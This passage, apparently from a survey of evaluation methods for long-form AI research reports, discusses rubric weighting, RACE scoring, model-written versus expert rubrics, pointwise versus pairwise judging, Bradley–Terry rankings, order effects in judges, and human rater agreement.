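Criteria with weights of ±4 or ±5 are "mandatory", meaning that an adequate answer has to satisfy them, and the rest are optional. However, an answer that fails a mandatory criterion loses only four or five points, so it can still get a high total.

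| Deep research system (2025 versions) | Score with partial credit | Score without partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

All three systems failed most often on implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed reader expects even though the question doesn't ask for them, such as the depot's grid connection in the bus example. Most of these failures involved optional criteria. Mandatory criteria accounted for more of the failures on explicit requirements and on combining information from several sources. Scores also fell slightly as questions required longer chains of reasoning. Gemini averaged 71.9% on single-step questions and 66.1% on those with four or more dependent steps.

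### Choosing the weights

Weights also decide the result when a rater uses scales. Of the two bus answers, Answer A scored 7 for helpfulness, 9 for richness, 8 for insightfulness and 4 for readability, while Answer B scored 8, 5, 6 and 9. The table shows three ways to combine these scores.

| Weights, in the same order | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
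| 0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.15 | 7.55 | 6.50 |
| 0.30, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 | 6.45 | 7.50 |

In the second row, Answer A's score is 0.20 × 7 + 0.35 × 9 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.15 × 4 = 7.55. The answers and their ratings are the same in every row, but changing the weights changes the winner. The second row's weights might suit the transport engineer, and the third row's the councillor.

Weights are value judgements, so no experiment can show which row is correct. Researchers could survey engineers or councillors and fit the weights to their preferences, but they would still have to decide whose preferences to use. Choosing equal weights is also a value judgement, because it makes a point of readability worth as much as a point of insight. A checklist can also contain weights that nobody chose. If its writer happens to list ten criteria for richness and two for readability, all worth the same, richness counts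 five times as much as readability.

*WinSyn* weights completeness and soundness at 0.30 each, relevance and faithfulness to the retrieved documents at 0.15 each, and readability at 0.10, and describes these weights as a subjective view of what matters. It also has the judge give an overall score that is not a fixed average. On one of its four datasets, the more complete of two systems had the higher weighted score, 0.755 to 0.710, but the lower overall score, 2.85 to 2.96 out of 5.

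### RACE, step by step

A language model can also choose the weights separately for each question. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 100 research tasks from 22 fields, written by experienced specialists. Its scoring method, RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation), has four dimensions: comprehensiveness (close to richness), insight (including originality as well as depth), instruction following and readability.

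Like a checklist, RACE uses criteria specific to the question, but the judge scores each one from 0 to 10, as on a scale.

1. A model removes the citations from the report, because long or complicated ones can distort the judge's scores. RACE therefore doesn't assess sourcing. A separate method called FACT checks whether the cited pages support the claims.
2. The judge reads the question and divides a total weight of 1 among the four dimensions. It does this several times, and the program takes the average for each dimension. The prompt includes an example about investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars, with 0.35 for insight, 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability.
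3. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria that suit the question and gives them weights that add up to 1. In the prompt's example about remote work and commercial property, covering the effects on offices, shops and industrial buildings gets 0.20 of the weight for comprehensiveness, and examining differences between cities gets 0.15.
4. The judge reads the report next to a reference report on the same question and scores both on every criterion. This is not quite pairwise comparison, because each report gets its own scores. Du and colleagues added the reference after finding that judges gave uniformly high scores to reports they read alone.
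5. The program averages the criterion scores within each dimension, using the weights from step 3, and then averages the dimensions, using the weights from step 2. This gives one intermediate score for the report and one for the reference.

The last calculation makes the result relative:

final score = report's intermediate score / (report's intermediate score + reference's intermediate score)

Suppose the reference gets 8.00 and the judge scores the bus answers as in the second row of the weights table, using helpfulness in place of instruction following. Answer A then gets 7.55 / (7.55 + 8.00), which is 0.486, or 48.6 on the published scale of 0 to 100. Answer B gets 6.50 / (6.50 + 8.00), or 44.8. Dividing by the sum reduces the gap between the answers from more than one point out of 10 to less than four out of 100.

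A score of 50 means that the judge rated the report as highly as the reference. To reach 66.7, a report needs twice the reference's intermediate score, and it can reach 100 only if the reference gets zero. The best system's 48.9 therefore means that its reports scored roughly 96% as high as the references. Those reports could have been excellent or mediocre, depending on how good the references were. RACE scores are easy to misread as percentages of a perfect mark. Sharma and colleagues, for example, treat leading systems' scores of below 50% on *DeepResearch Bench* as consistent with their own finding that no system met 70% of their rubrics.

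The references came from Gemini's deep research system in April 2025, and the same system, tested late that month, scored best. A score close to 50 is expected when a system is compared with itself. The judge was also a Gemini model, so its scores may be biased towards Gemini. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the judge's average scores for the four tested systems had a correlation of 0.995 with those from human experts, although a high correlation is not hard to get with only four systems.

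Du and colleagues also removed parts of RACE to see what each one contributed. They used 50 of the Chinese tasks, each with reports from four systems, which gives 300 pairs of reports. The table shows how often the report that each version scored higher also had the higher average score from the experts.

| Version | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.3% |
| Without weights | 71.1% |
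| With the same criteria for every question | 68.3% |
| Without a reference report | 66.6% |
| A plain instruction to score the report | 58.9% |

Removing the reference changed about 14 of the 300 results, while removing all the weights changed less than one on average. The weights mattered less here than in the bus example, probably because the tested systems differed less in their strengths than Answers A and B do. On the full benchmark, Gemini's average was the highest of the four on three dimensions and only 0.09 points behind OpenAI's on instruction following. If one report is better at everything, it wins with any positive weights. Elaborate weighting matters most for comparing answers that are good in different ways.

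RACE scores from different dates may also not be comparable, because a new judge may score the same report higher or lower. *DeepResearch Bench* replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.5 as its official judge in May 2026 because Google was about to withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer systems also now score higher than the reference reports. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 58.0 for their system DuMate-DeepResearch, which corresponds to an intermediate score about 38% higher than the reference's.

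### Criteria from experts and from models

In RACE, a language model writes the criteria, applies them and supplies the report used for comparison. Sharma and colleagues object that this is circular and leaves little room for human oversight. If the model has not learned that a depot's grid connection can limit a bus fleet, it won't write a criterion about it or mark a report down for leaving it out. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026), a later benchmark from the team behind RACE, also warns that model-written criteria can differ from what human experts want. Its criteria come from expert-written reports, and each is a fact or inference that a good report should contain.

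Other benchmarks also use existing expert writing to avoid paying for thousands of hours of new work. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one called ResearchQA, which has 21,400 questions in 75 fields. Its rubrics combine criteria from published survey papers, criteria from a model's own knowledge, and checks on citations. ResearchQA is much larger than *ResearchRubrics*, but its rubrics are less detailed, averaging about 7.5 criteria per question compared with 26.

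Dhole and Agichtein tested how well a model can write rubrics with different amounts of help. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote criteria for 300 HealthBench questions under three conditions. In the first, it worked alone. In the second, it saw physicians' rubrics for 20 randomly chosen questions. In the third, a program retrieved physicians' rubrics for the 20 questions most similar to the one at hand and added them to the prompt. A judge then used each set of rubrics to score the same physician-written answers.

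| Source of the rubric | Rank correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics | Average score of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Model with random examples | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Model with similar examples (retrieval) | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians | 1.000 | 0.366 |

Answers written by physicians scored below zero on average under the rubrics that the model wrote unaided. One published rubric suggests a reason. It is for a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. The model wrote five sensible but vague positive criteria, worth 17 points in total, and five negative criteria, worth −17. But it worded all five negative criteria as good behaviour. For example, "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" carries −5 points, so a judge that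 applies it literally has to deduct five points from an answer for being careful. An ideal answer would meet all ten criteria and score (17 − 17)/17, which is zero.

A negative criterion has to describe the fault itself, such as "suggests managing complications at home". In the rubric the model wrote with retrieval for the same question, only one of the twelve criteria has this mistake. The rubric is also more specific, with criteria about danger signs and preparing for transport. Across the questions, retrieval reduced the share of the physicians' criteria with no close match in the model's rubric from 56% to 41%, and the share of the model's criteria with no match among the physicians' from 56% to 42%. An unmatched criterion from the model is not necessarily bad, since a physician could have overlooked it.

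Retrieval also increased repetition, raising the share of closely similar pairs of criteria from 13% to 17%. In the rubric about labour, one criterion gives 10 points for stressing the need for transfer to a better-equipped hospital, another gives 10 for explaining that complications require rapid transfer, and a third takes away 10 for failing to emphasise transfer. An answer that omits transfer therefore scores 30 points lower than one that meets all three criteria, in a rubric with only 57 positive points. Transfer probably deserves a lot of weight here, and the physicians' rubric also counts it several times, but repetition can set the weight by accident.

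Larger models may well write better rubrics than Qwen3-14B. But retrieval can only extend experts' work to new questions, not replace it, because it needs good rubrics that experts have already written for similar questions.

Letting a model rewrite criteria that people have written also seems risky. Sharma and colleagues had a model add qualifications and examples to their criteria, then measured how well judges agreed with human raters. They used macro F1, which accounts for both wrongly given and wrongly withheld verdicts, averages the result over the possible verdicts, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For met-or-unmet verdicts, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The researchers suspect that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. Short examples written by people raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03.

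A team with a limited budget might have a model draft the criteria and experts correct them. Sharma and colleagues decided against this because reviewers may anchor on the draft and overlook missing criteria. In the bus example, a reviewer would probably correct a wrong weight for purchase price more readily than notice that the grid connection was missing.

### How an average can hide a fatal fault

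A dangerous answer can score highly even on a well-written rubric. In the physicians' rubric for the woman in labour, the positive criteria are worth 75 points in total. The largest penalty, −10, is for advice to pull strongly on the baby's head if the shoulders get stuck. An answer that met every positive criterion but also gave this advice would score 65/75, or 87%.

The penalty looks severe next to a single criterion, but it is small relative to the total and matters less as a rubric gets longer. A much larger penalty would reduce this problem, but the score would still be a sum, so enough good points could offset any bad one.

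A rubric can instead cap the score. Under *WinSyn*'s prompt for the overall score, an answer without key information can get at most 3 out of 5, even if everything in it is correct. A rubric for the bus question could likewise limit an answer to 3 if it recommends buses that can't complete their daily routes. But a single wrong verdict by the judge can then ruin a good answer's score, so caps are best kept for faults that a judge can recognise reliably.

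The published formula in *ResearchRubrics* only gives mandatory criteria heavier weights, though they could instead cap the score. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% might reflect dangerous gaps in the core requirements or just a lack of polish. Publishing the number of failed mandatory criteria next to the average would let readers tell these cases apart without changing the formula.

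## Should answers be scored alone or side by side?

Whether to score answers alone (pointwise) or side by side (pairwise) depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. A councillor who wants to know whether a bus report is good enough to act on needs a pointwise score, because the better of two reports may still leave out something essential, such as the depot's grid connection. But two reports that both score 8 out of 10 can differ in ways that matter, and a pairwise comparison is more likely to reveal those differences.

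### The case for separate scores

Pointwise scoring takes fewer judgements when there are many systems. Scoring n reports on a question takes n judgements, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. That is 9 judgements against 36 for nine systems, and 18 against 153 for eighteen. Comparisons are also hard work for people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the 16 annotators read both reports in full, then reread them side by side on four dimensions before choosing one.

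A pointwise score also keeps its meaning when other systems are added or removed. A report that covers 70% of a checklist this year will still cover 70% next year if the checklist and the judge stay the same.

Separate scores also seem harder to sway with style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and had a model make the one the judge had liked less more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. Judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% of cases with separate scores. In another test, judges assessed only how well answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair did so equally well. Separate scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges that compared the answers called a tie in only 2% to 7%.

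The judges were open models from 2024, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. Part of the stability of separate scores could come from a lack of sensitivity, since a judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely change its verdict. But this can't be the whole explanation. When one answer broke some of the instructions, an assertive tone in that answer made comparisons much less accurate but barely changed how reliably separate scores identified the better answer.

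*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a related problem with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. When each model scored two responses separately, the scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, respectively, yet both models still picked a winner when they compared the responses side by side. On many questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

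### The case for comparisons

The main weakness of separate scores is that judges use only a small part of the scale. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that scores for research reports bunched at 80 and 85, and that judges were about 25 percentage points more accurate when they compared reports than when they scored them separately. A second report gives the judge something to measure the first one against. RACE, the scoring method of *DeepResearch Bench*, gets some of this benefit by giving the judge a reference alongside every report.

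Seeing answers side by side can help judges even when the rubric is detailed. *MENLO* (2025) had models grade how native-like answers were in 47 languages, using detailed descriptions of each grade. Judges that saw two answers together were up to 18% more accurate at picking the one people preferred than judges that scored each answer alone. Adding worked examples to the instructions for scoring answers alone made little difference to this gap.

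*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), however, had models rate texts for qualities such as grandstanding and found that separate scores tended to work better than comparisons while costing less. Each score was an average of all the values the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. A model that gave 7 a 60% probability and 8 a 40% probability would therefore produce a 7.4, which may have prevented the bunching that Liu and colleagues saw. Comparisons probably help most when the alternative is a single whole number on a broad scale.

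### From comparisons to a ranking

A list of wins and losses is not yet a ranking, especially if nobody has compared some of the pairs. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a positive number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

chance that A beats B = a / (a + b)

Suppose judges prefer system A to system C in 18 of 30 comparisons (60%), and C to B in 20 of 30 (67%). If B's strength is 1, C's is 2, because 2/(2 + 1) is 67%, and A's is 3, because 3/(3 + 2) is 60%. The model predicts that A will beat B in 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of comparisons, although no judge has compared the two. Real results rarely fit this neatly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

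Strengths of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions as 3, 2 and 1, because only the ratios matter. Three excellent systems and three useless ones could therefore have the same strengths, so the model can't show whether any of them is good enough. A system's average win rate also depends on which systems it is compared with. A's expected win rate against B and C is 67.5%, but adding a system with strength 6 lowers A's average to 56%, even though A's reports haven't changed.

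The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. According to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), researchers often count a tie as half a win for each side or use the Davidson model, an extension with an extra parameter for ties. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025), Bradley–Terry rankings with many ties still separated the systems poorly and needed many more comparisons to become stable. Estimates can also be unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected, according to *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026). In the example above, the model compares A and B only through their results against C.

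The model also can't represent preferences that go in a circle. A judge might prefer A's bus report to B's for its analysis, B's to C's for its evidence, and C's to A's for its clarity. No set of strengths fits all three verdicts, so any ranking contradicts at least one. Tripathi and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in 10.8% of samples with a small Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a larger one.

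### Order effects

Some judges favour an answer because of its position. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave verdicts that depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts for only 142 pairs and slightly favoured the second summary.

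Judges differ in whether they favour the first or second answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot answers containing advertising. Most leaned towards the version shown second, but Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the one shown first. Only GPT-5.4 had no clear preference in either test condition. *DIAL* (2026) notes that order effects also vary with the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so a correction that works for one judge or task may not work for another.

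The simplest remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. If the judge picks the second answer both times, the result is a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. Researchers can also add an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if appearing second multiplies an answer's strength by 1.5, the second of two equally good answers wins 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60%, of the time. Once researchers have estimated this factor, they can remove its effect from the ranking.

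Pointwise scoring also has order effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave judges a five-level scale and rotated the order of the levels. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time. Reordering the levels changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several orders helped some judges, and for those judges three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

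### CompareDR: a combination of both methods

In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used each method for the qualities they thought it suited. They took 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, from *DeepResearch Bench*, *DeepResearch Bench II* and *ResearchRubrics*, and collected 360 reports from nine systems. Language models drafted the criteria, mostly from those benchmarks' rubrics. Three people reviewed the drafts, and the researchers settled the wording before scoring any reports.

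| Dimension | Pointwise criteria | Pairwise criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (meeting the task's requirements, including coverage) | 669 | 0 |
| Evidence | 106 | 38 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 98 |
| Synthesis | 0 | 67 |
| Readability | 1 | 120 |
| Total | 776 | 323 |

Reasoning and synthesis together correspond roughly to insightfulness. In a market analysis, a grader using a pointwise criterion might check whether the report gives the assumptions behind a spending estimate. With a pairwise criterion, the grader might compare one report's forecast scenarios with another's analysis of consumer groups and decide which adds more to the answer.

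The scoring works as follows.

1. The judge, GPT-5.5, gives each report a score from 1 to 5 on every pointwise criterion, using a written description of the levels.
2. For comparisons of content, the judge first maps the claims in each report and how they support one another. It uses the map to find the passages that bear on each criterion. For readability, it reads both reports in full.
3. The judge chooses one of five verdicts on each pairwise criterion, from clearly worse to clearly better, and does this in both orders.
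4. If an important claim is in doubt, another model checks it against the cited pages and, if necessary, searches for more evidence.
5. An extension of the Bradley–Terry model, with room for ties and degrees of preference, turns the comparisons into scores from 0 to 100. A program combines these with the pointwise scores, giving responsiveness and evidence 30% of the total each, and insight and readability 20% each.

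The order of the reports affected even this judge's verdicts. In 6,783 comparisons, swapping the reports reversed the winner 6.5% of the time and changed a tie into a win, or a win into a tie, another 2.4% of the time.

### How well CompareDR matched human preferences

A member of the project team compared 80 pairs of reports, two for each task, without seeing the names of the systems or the machine verdicts. The reviewer could choose either report or call a tie. Wu and colleagues then counted how often each automatic method made the same choice.

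| Method | Matches out of 80 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of both methods | 69 | 86.25% |
| Plain comparison of the full reports | 67 | 83.75% |
| Pairwise criteria only | 66 | 82.50% |
| OpenRS, which writes new criteria for each pair | 63 | 78.75% |
| Pointwise criteria only | 62 | 77.50% |
| Scoring methods of the original benchmarks | 51 | 63.75% |

The hybrid beat the plain comparison by only two pairs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points, so the result doesn't show that 1,099 criteria work better than having the same model read two reports and choose one. The criteria do give developers more detail about what is wrong with a report. Checking claims against sources didn't change overall agreement, which was 69 out of 80 either way.

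In the table, comparisons beat separate scores by four pairs, but that lead can't be attributed to the comparison format alone because the two sets of criteria measure different qualities. The pointwise set mostly covers responsiveness and evidence, while the pairwise set leaves out responsiveness. The pairwise version also reused findings from the pointwise assessment.

The reviewer judged seven pairs to be ties, and the hybrid identified none of them. On the other 73 pairs, it agreed with the reviewer 69 times, or 95%. The hybrid may have missed the ties partly because two reports counted as tied only if their scores were within one point of each other on a 100-point scale.

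Agreement was lower on individual dimensions than overall: 79% for reasoning, 73% for synthesis, 68% for readability, 65% for responsiveness and 59% for evidence. A single reviewer's ratings can't separate disagreement caused by the judge from disagreement that would also arise between people. Many of the researchers work at Meituan, whose LongCat system came a close second in the benchmark, so a replication by another team would be useful.

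### Can the methods detect a better version of the same report?

Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the two methods. They had an AI coding agent write three revisions of one report per task, one better, one worse and one of equal quality. Three people reviewed the plans for these changes, and a further human review confirmed the results. Each method scored the original and the revision, and the difference in scores determined whether the revision counted as an improvement, a deterioration or neither. One revision lacked a score from one method, which left 119 revisions.

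For comparison, the researchers rewrote the pairwise criteria as 1-to-5 scales covering the same qualities and had the same judge score every report alone.

| Human verdict on the revision | Hybrid correct | Pointwise version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Worse | 19 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Equal | 26 of 39 | 29 of 39 |
| All revisions | 77 of 119 (64.7%) | 49 of 119 (41.2%) |

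The pointwise version missed most of the improvements. RACE also got 41.2% right, though with a different judge. The next table shows whether each method detected the change in the dimension that the revision targeted. It has 123 judgements because some revisions had more than one target.

| Target dimension | Hybrid correct | Pointwise version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 21 of 25 (84.0%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
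| Reasoning | 32 of 56 (57.1%) | 27 of 56 (48.2%) |
| Synthesis | 8 of 22 (36.4%) | 7 of 22 (31.8%) |
| Evidence | 8 of 18 (44.4%) | 9 of 18 (50.0%) |
| Responsiveness | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Most of the hybrid's advantage comes from readability. On the other four dimensions combined, the hybrid was right in 49 of 98 cases and the pointwise version in 44. The evidence that comparisons help is therefore much stronger for readability than for insight.

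These percentages are probably too optimistic for new reports. Each method needs a threshold for how large a score difference counts as a real change, and the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these same revisions. They did this for every method, so it doesn't obviously favour the hybrid. But each method had to use a single threshold for all five dimensions, and the pointwise version's threshold may have suited readability badly.

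The test may also have made side-by-side comparison easier than it would be in ordinary use. The hybrid compared revisions with their originals, where an edit stands out because the rest of the text is nearly the same, while two systems' reports on electric buses would differ almost everywhere. The revisions also mostly kept the originals' facts and topics, so they hardly tested coverage, which the hybrid scores pointwise.

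### Which method suits which quality?

Richness is best scored one answer at a time, with a checklist. A grader can check whether a bus report gives the cost of a depot charger without reading another report, and the list of unmet criteria shows the councillor what is missing. Answers are also best scored alone for factual support, where comparisons gave no advantage in the revision test.

*LiveResearchBench* (2025) settled on a similar division. In its early trials, a single rating from 0 to 10 agreed with people less than 60% of the time on every quality, even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges. The judges tended to overlook errors in reports that seemed good overall. The benchmark therefore used yes-or-no checklists for coverage and presentation, error counts for consistency and missing citations, and pairwise comparison for depth of analysis. Checklists and error counts also score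 each report alone, so the failure of the single rating is not a reason to abandon that approach.

Comparison seems the better way to judge insightfulness, because it is easier to recognise which of two analyses explains more than to describe in advance what a good analysis will contain. In *LiveResearchBench*, a human expert agreed with the judges' verdicts on depth in 95% of 40 comparisons. However, these were comparisons on which three judge models had already agreed, so they were probably the easier ones. The small difference on reasoning in the revision test also makes this conclusion tentative.

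The choice for readability depends on what the rubric means by it. *LiveResearchBench* uses a checklist of ten items, such as correct spelling, complete tables and references that match the citations, which a judge can check without a second report. But the revision test strongly favours comparison for judging how easily a reader can follow the whole argument. Readability verdicts, however, depend more on the order of the reports than verdicts overall do. GPT-5.5 favoured the same report in both orders 87% of the time on readability, compared with 91% across all dimensions. In a small pilot by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 64% of the time on readability, and whenever it reversed its choice of winner, it had picked the first report in both orders. Readability comparisons therefore need to be run in both orders.

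None of these experiments scored helpfulness under that name, but it seems to need both methods. A grader can use a pointwise criterion to check whether the report recommends which bus routes to convert first, then compare two recommendations to judge which would be more useful to the city.

Comparisons need not cover every pair of systems. Wu and colleagues simulated adding a new system to six existing ones, comparing it with two randomly chosen opponents per task instead of all six. This cut the estimated number of tokens for evaluating the new system by 64% and changed its total score by only 0.32 points on average. The new system got the same rank as in the full comparison 93% of the time. For two systems with almost equal scores, the rank matched only 74% and 78% of the time, respectively, so close contests still need more comparisons.

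## Do human raters agree on what makes a long answer good?

Researchers usually test an automatic score by comparing it with human ratings, since people will read the answers. But the test is only as good as those ratings, and most papers say little about them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated longer generated texts. The papers most often used three raters. Only about half of the papers with more than one rater reported how well the raters agreed, and only about half of all the papers included the guidelines the raters followed.

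Human ratings can be inconsistent for several reasons. The volunteers who compared ELI5 answers for Krishna and colleagues got tired and often didn't know the subject. Raters may also weigh the dimensions differently, or use the same scale differently, so that a 7 from one person means the same as a 5 from another.

### What experts look for

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) addressed raters' lack of subject knowledge by hiring 13 freelancers, each with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields. These experts chose the better of two answers to the same Reddit question and explained their choice in a paragraph, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question. In 75 of the 140 pairs, GPT-3 had written one answer and a person the other. In the remaining 65, people had written both answers, and one had more Reddit upvotes.

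| Field | Fleiss' kappa | Chose GPT-3 over the human answer | Chose the answer with more upvotes | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.65 | 24.4% | 80% | 3 |
| Biology | 0.52 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 3 |
| Physics | 0.50 | 65% | 50% | 2 |
| Economics | 0.40 | 90% | 60% | 2 |
| Law | – | 90% | 60% | 1 |
| Technology | – | 60% | 40% | 1 |
| Chemistry | – | 50% | 70% | 1 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance as Cohen's does, but works for more than two raters. Three fields had only one expert, so they have no kappa, and the 90% in law represents nine choices by one person. Agreement in the other fields was moderate at best, except in history. The historians may have had easier choices, because the human answers to their questions averaged 356 words and GPT-3's only 85. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that experts agreed more when comparing clearly different systems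 than when comparing the best ones.

The experts' explanations show how two qualified people can disagree. One question asked how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once, and one of the answers compared sound to ocean waves that merge into a new pattern. A physics expert rejected this answer because ocean waves are transverse (the water moves up and down) while sound waves are longitudinal (the air moves back and forth). Another expert preferred it because the image made the idea easy to follow. They were weighing accuracy against readability. (Water in ocean waves actually moves in both directions, so even the expert's correction was not quite right.)

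Xu and colleagues also compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) who had rated answers from OpenAI's WebGPT system. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowdworkers' choices. The crowdworkers more often relied on conciseness or specific details. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

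The contrast between the groups is probably exaggerated. They rated different questions, and the experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 174 words against 46. The experts' form also included direct questions about factual errors and parts of the question left unanswered.

Xu and colleagues concluded that an overall score for a long answer "is not meaningful", because qualities such as completeness and conciseness can conflict and raters value them differently. They recommended scoring the qualities separately.

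### Can one score sum up an answer?

Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, scored the qualities separately but then combined them into one number. Crowdworkers rated 1,200 answers to 300 Reddit questions, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. Each answer got ratings from three workers, who also received ten web pages for checking facts. They scored factuality from 0 to 3, the amount of information from −1 (not enough) to 1 (too much), and formality from −1 (too casual) to 1 (too formal). They also gave an overall rating, called acceptability, from 0 to 3. The researchers then calculated how much each quality contributed to that rating:

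acceptability = 3 − 2.05 × (3 − factuality)/3 − 0.74 × |amount of information| − 0.34 × |formality|

The vertical bars mean the sign doesn't matter, so too much information lowers the predicted score as much as too little. Suppose an answer gets 2 for factuality, contains too little information and has the right tone. Its predicted acceptability is 3 − 0.68 − 0.74 − 0, or 1.58. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the workers' own acceptability scores on ratings the researchers had set aside for testing.

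Factuality predicted acceptability best, but its weight of 2.05 is for the full drop from accurate to completely inaccurate, which is three steps on the scale. A single step has a weight of 0.68, slightly less than the 0.74 for having too much or too little information. The correlation may also be inflated by a halo effect, because the same worker gave an answer all four ratings and might have marked up everything about an answer they liked overall.

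The workers agreed least about the quality that mattered most. Kamoda and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Its values can be read like those of kappa.

| Quality | Krippendorff's alpha | All three workers gave the same score | All three gave different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.31 | 22% | 19% |
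| Amount of information | 0.50 | 53% | 4% |
| Formality | 0.37 | 47% | 2% |
| Acceptability | 0.48 | 21% | 15% |

(Unanimous scores are less likely for factuality and acceptability because they have four possible scores and the others have three.) The paper's main text gives a much higher alpha of 0.74, calculated from all the ratings together. Pooling the ratings inflates agreement because the scales differ. If most factuality scores are 2 or 3 and most formality scores are around 0, workers appear to agree just by using each scale's usual range.

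The weight for factuality therefore reflects what the workers believed to be accurate, so an answer with a convincing but invented battery price could have scored 3. The formula also describes the priorities of only one group of crowdworkers, and it leaves out ease of understanding, the factor that most often decided choices in the explanations Xu and colleagues analysed. The formula does not refute their argument, but an overall score can still be useful if readers are told whose priorities it represents.

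Other studies also suggest that raters agree more when they have something definite to check. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated a chatbot's answers about student policies. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.89 on groundedness, or whether the retrieved documents support the answer, but 0.69 on correctness. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), four experts rated AI-written reports on medical images and agreed slightly more on completeness than on factual accuracy. This is another reason to score richness with a checklist.

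### What can a million preferences reveal?

LFQA-HP-1M, the dataset from Jahan and colleagues, has 1.3 million preferences on about 300,000 questions, far more than a study with 13 experts could cover. But very few of its "raters" had agreed to compare two answers. At least 95% of the preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. An answer counts as preferred if it has a higher score than one posted earlier, since the later answer had less time to collect votes. Nobody recorded the voters' reasons, and some may not have read both answers. The other preferences, only about 50,000, come from users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and from comparisons compiled by Xu and colleagues.

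Jahan and colleagues scored every answer in a varied sample of 5,074 pairs on nine features: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. They then used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature a weight, to predict the preferred answer from the differences in these scores. It was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o, the best of three model judges. With 1,416 pairs in the test set, that difference could easily be chance. For comparison, two people chose the same answer about 80% of the time in the expert study and 73% in the WebGPT study.

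The result shows that a weighted sum of separate scores can predict preferences about as well as a single verdict from a judge, while letting readers see which scores mattered. It doesn't show that evaluation can do without model judges, because the simple model still relies on language models to score coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency. Coherence and completeness have the largest positive weights of all its features (0.59 and 0.41).

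Factuality had a weight of only 0.05 in Jahan and colleagues' regression, although it was the best predictor for Kamoda and colleagues. One likely reason is that Kamoda and colleagues used raters' own factuality scores, while Jahan and colleagues used an automatic fact-checker. People may care about accuracy but often fail to notice errors. When features overlap, as relevance and completeness do, a regression can give one of them a negative weight to offset the others, so the weight of −0.31 for relevance does not show that readers dislike relevant answers.

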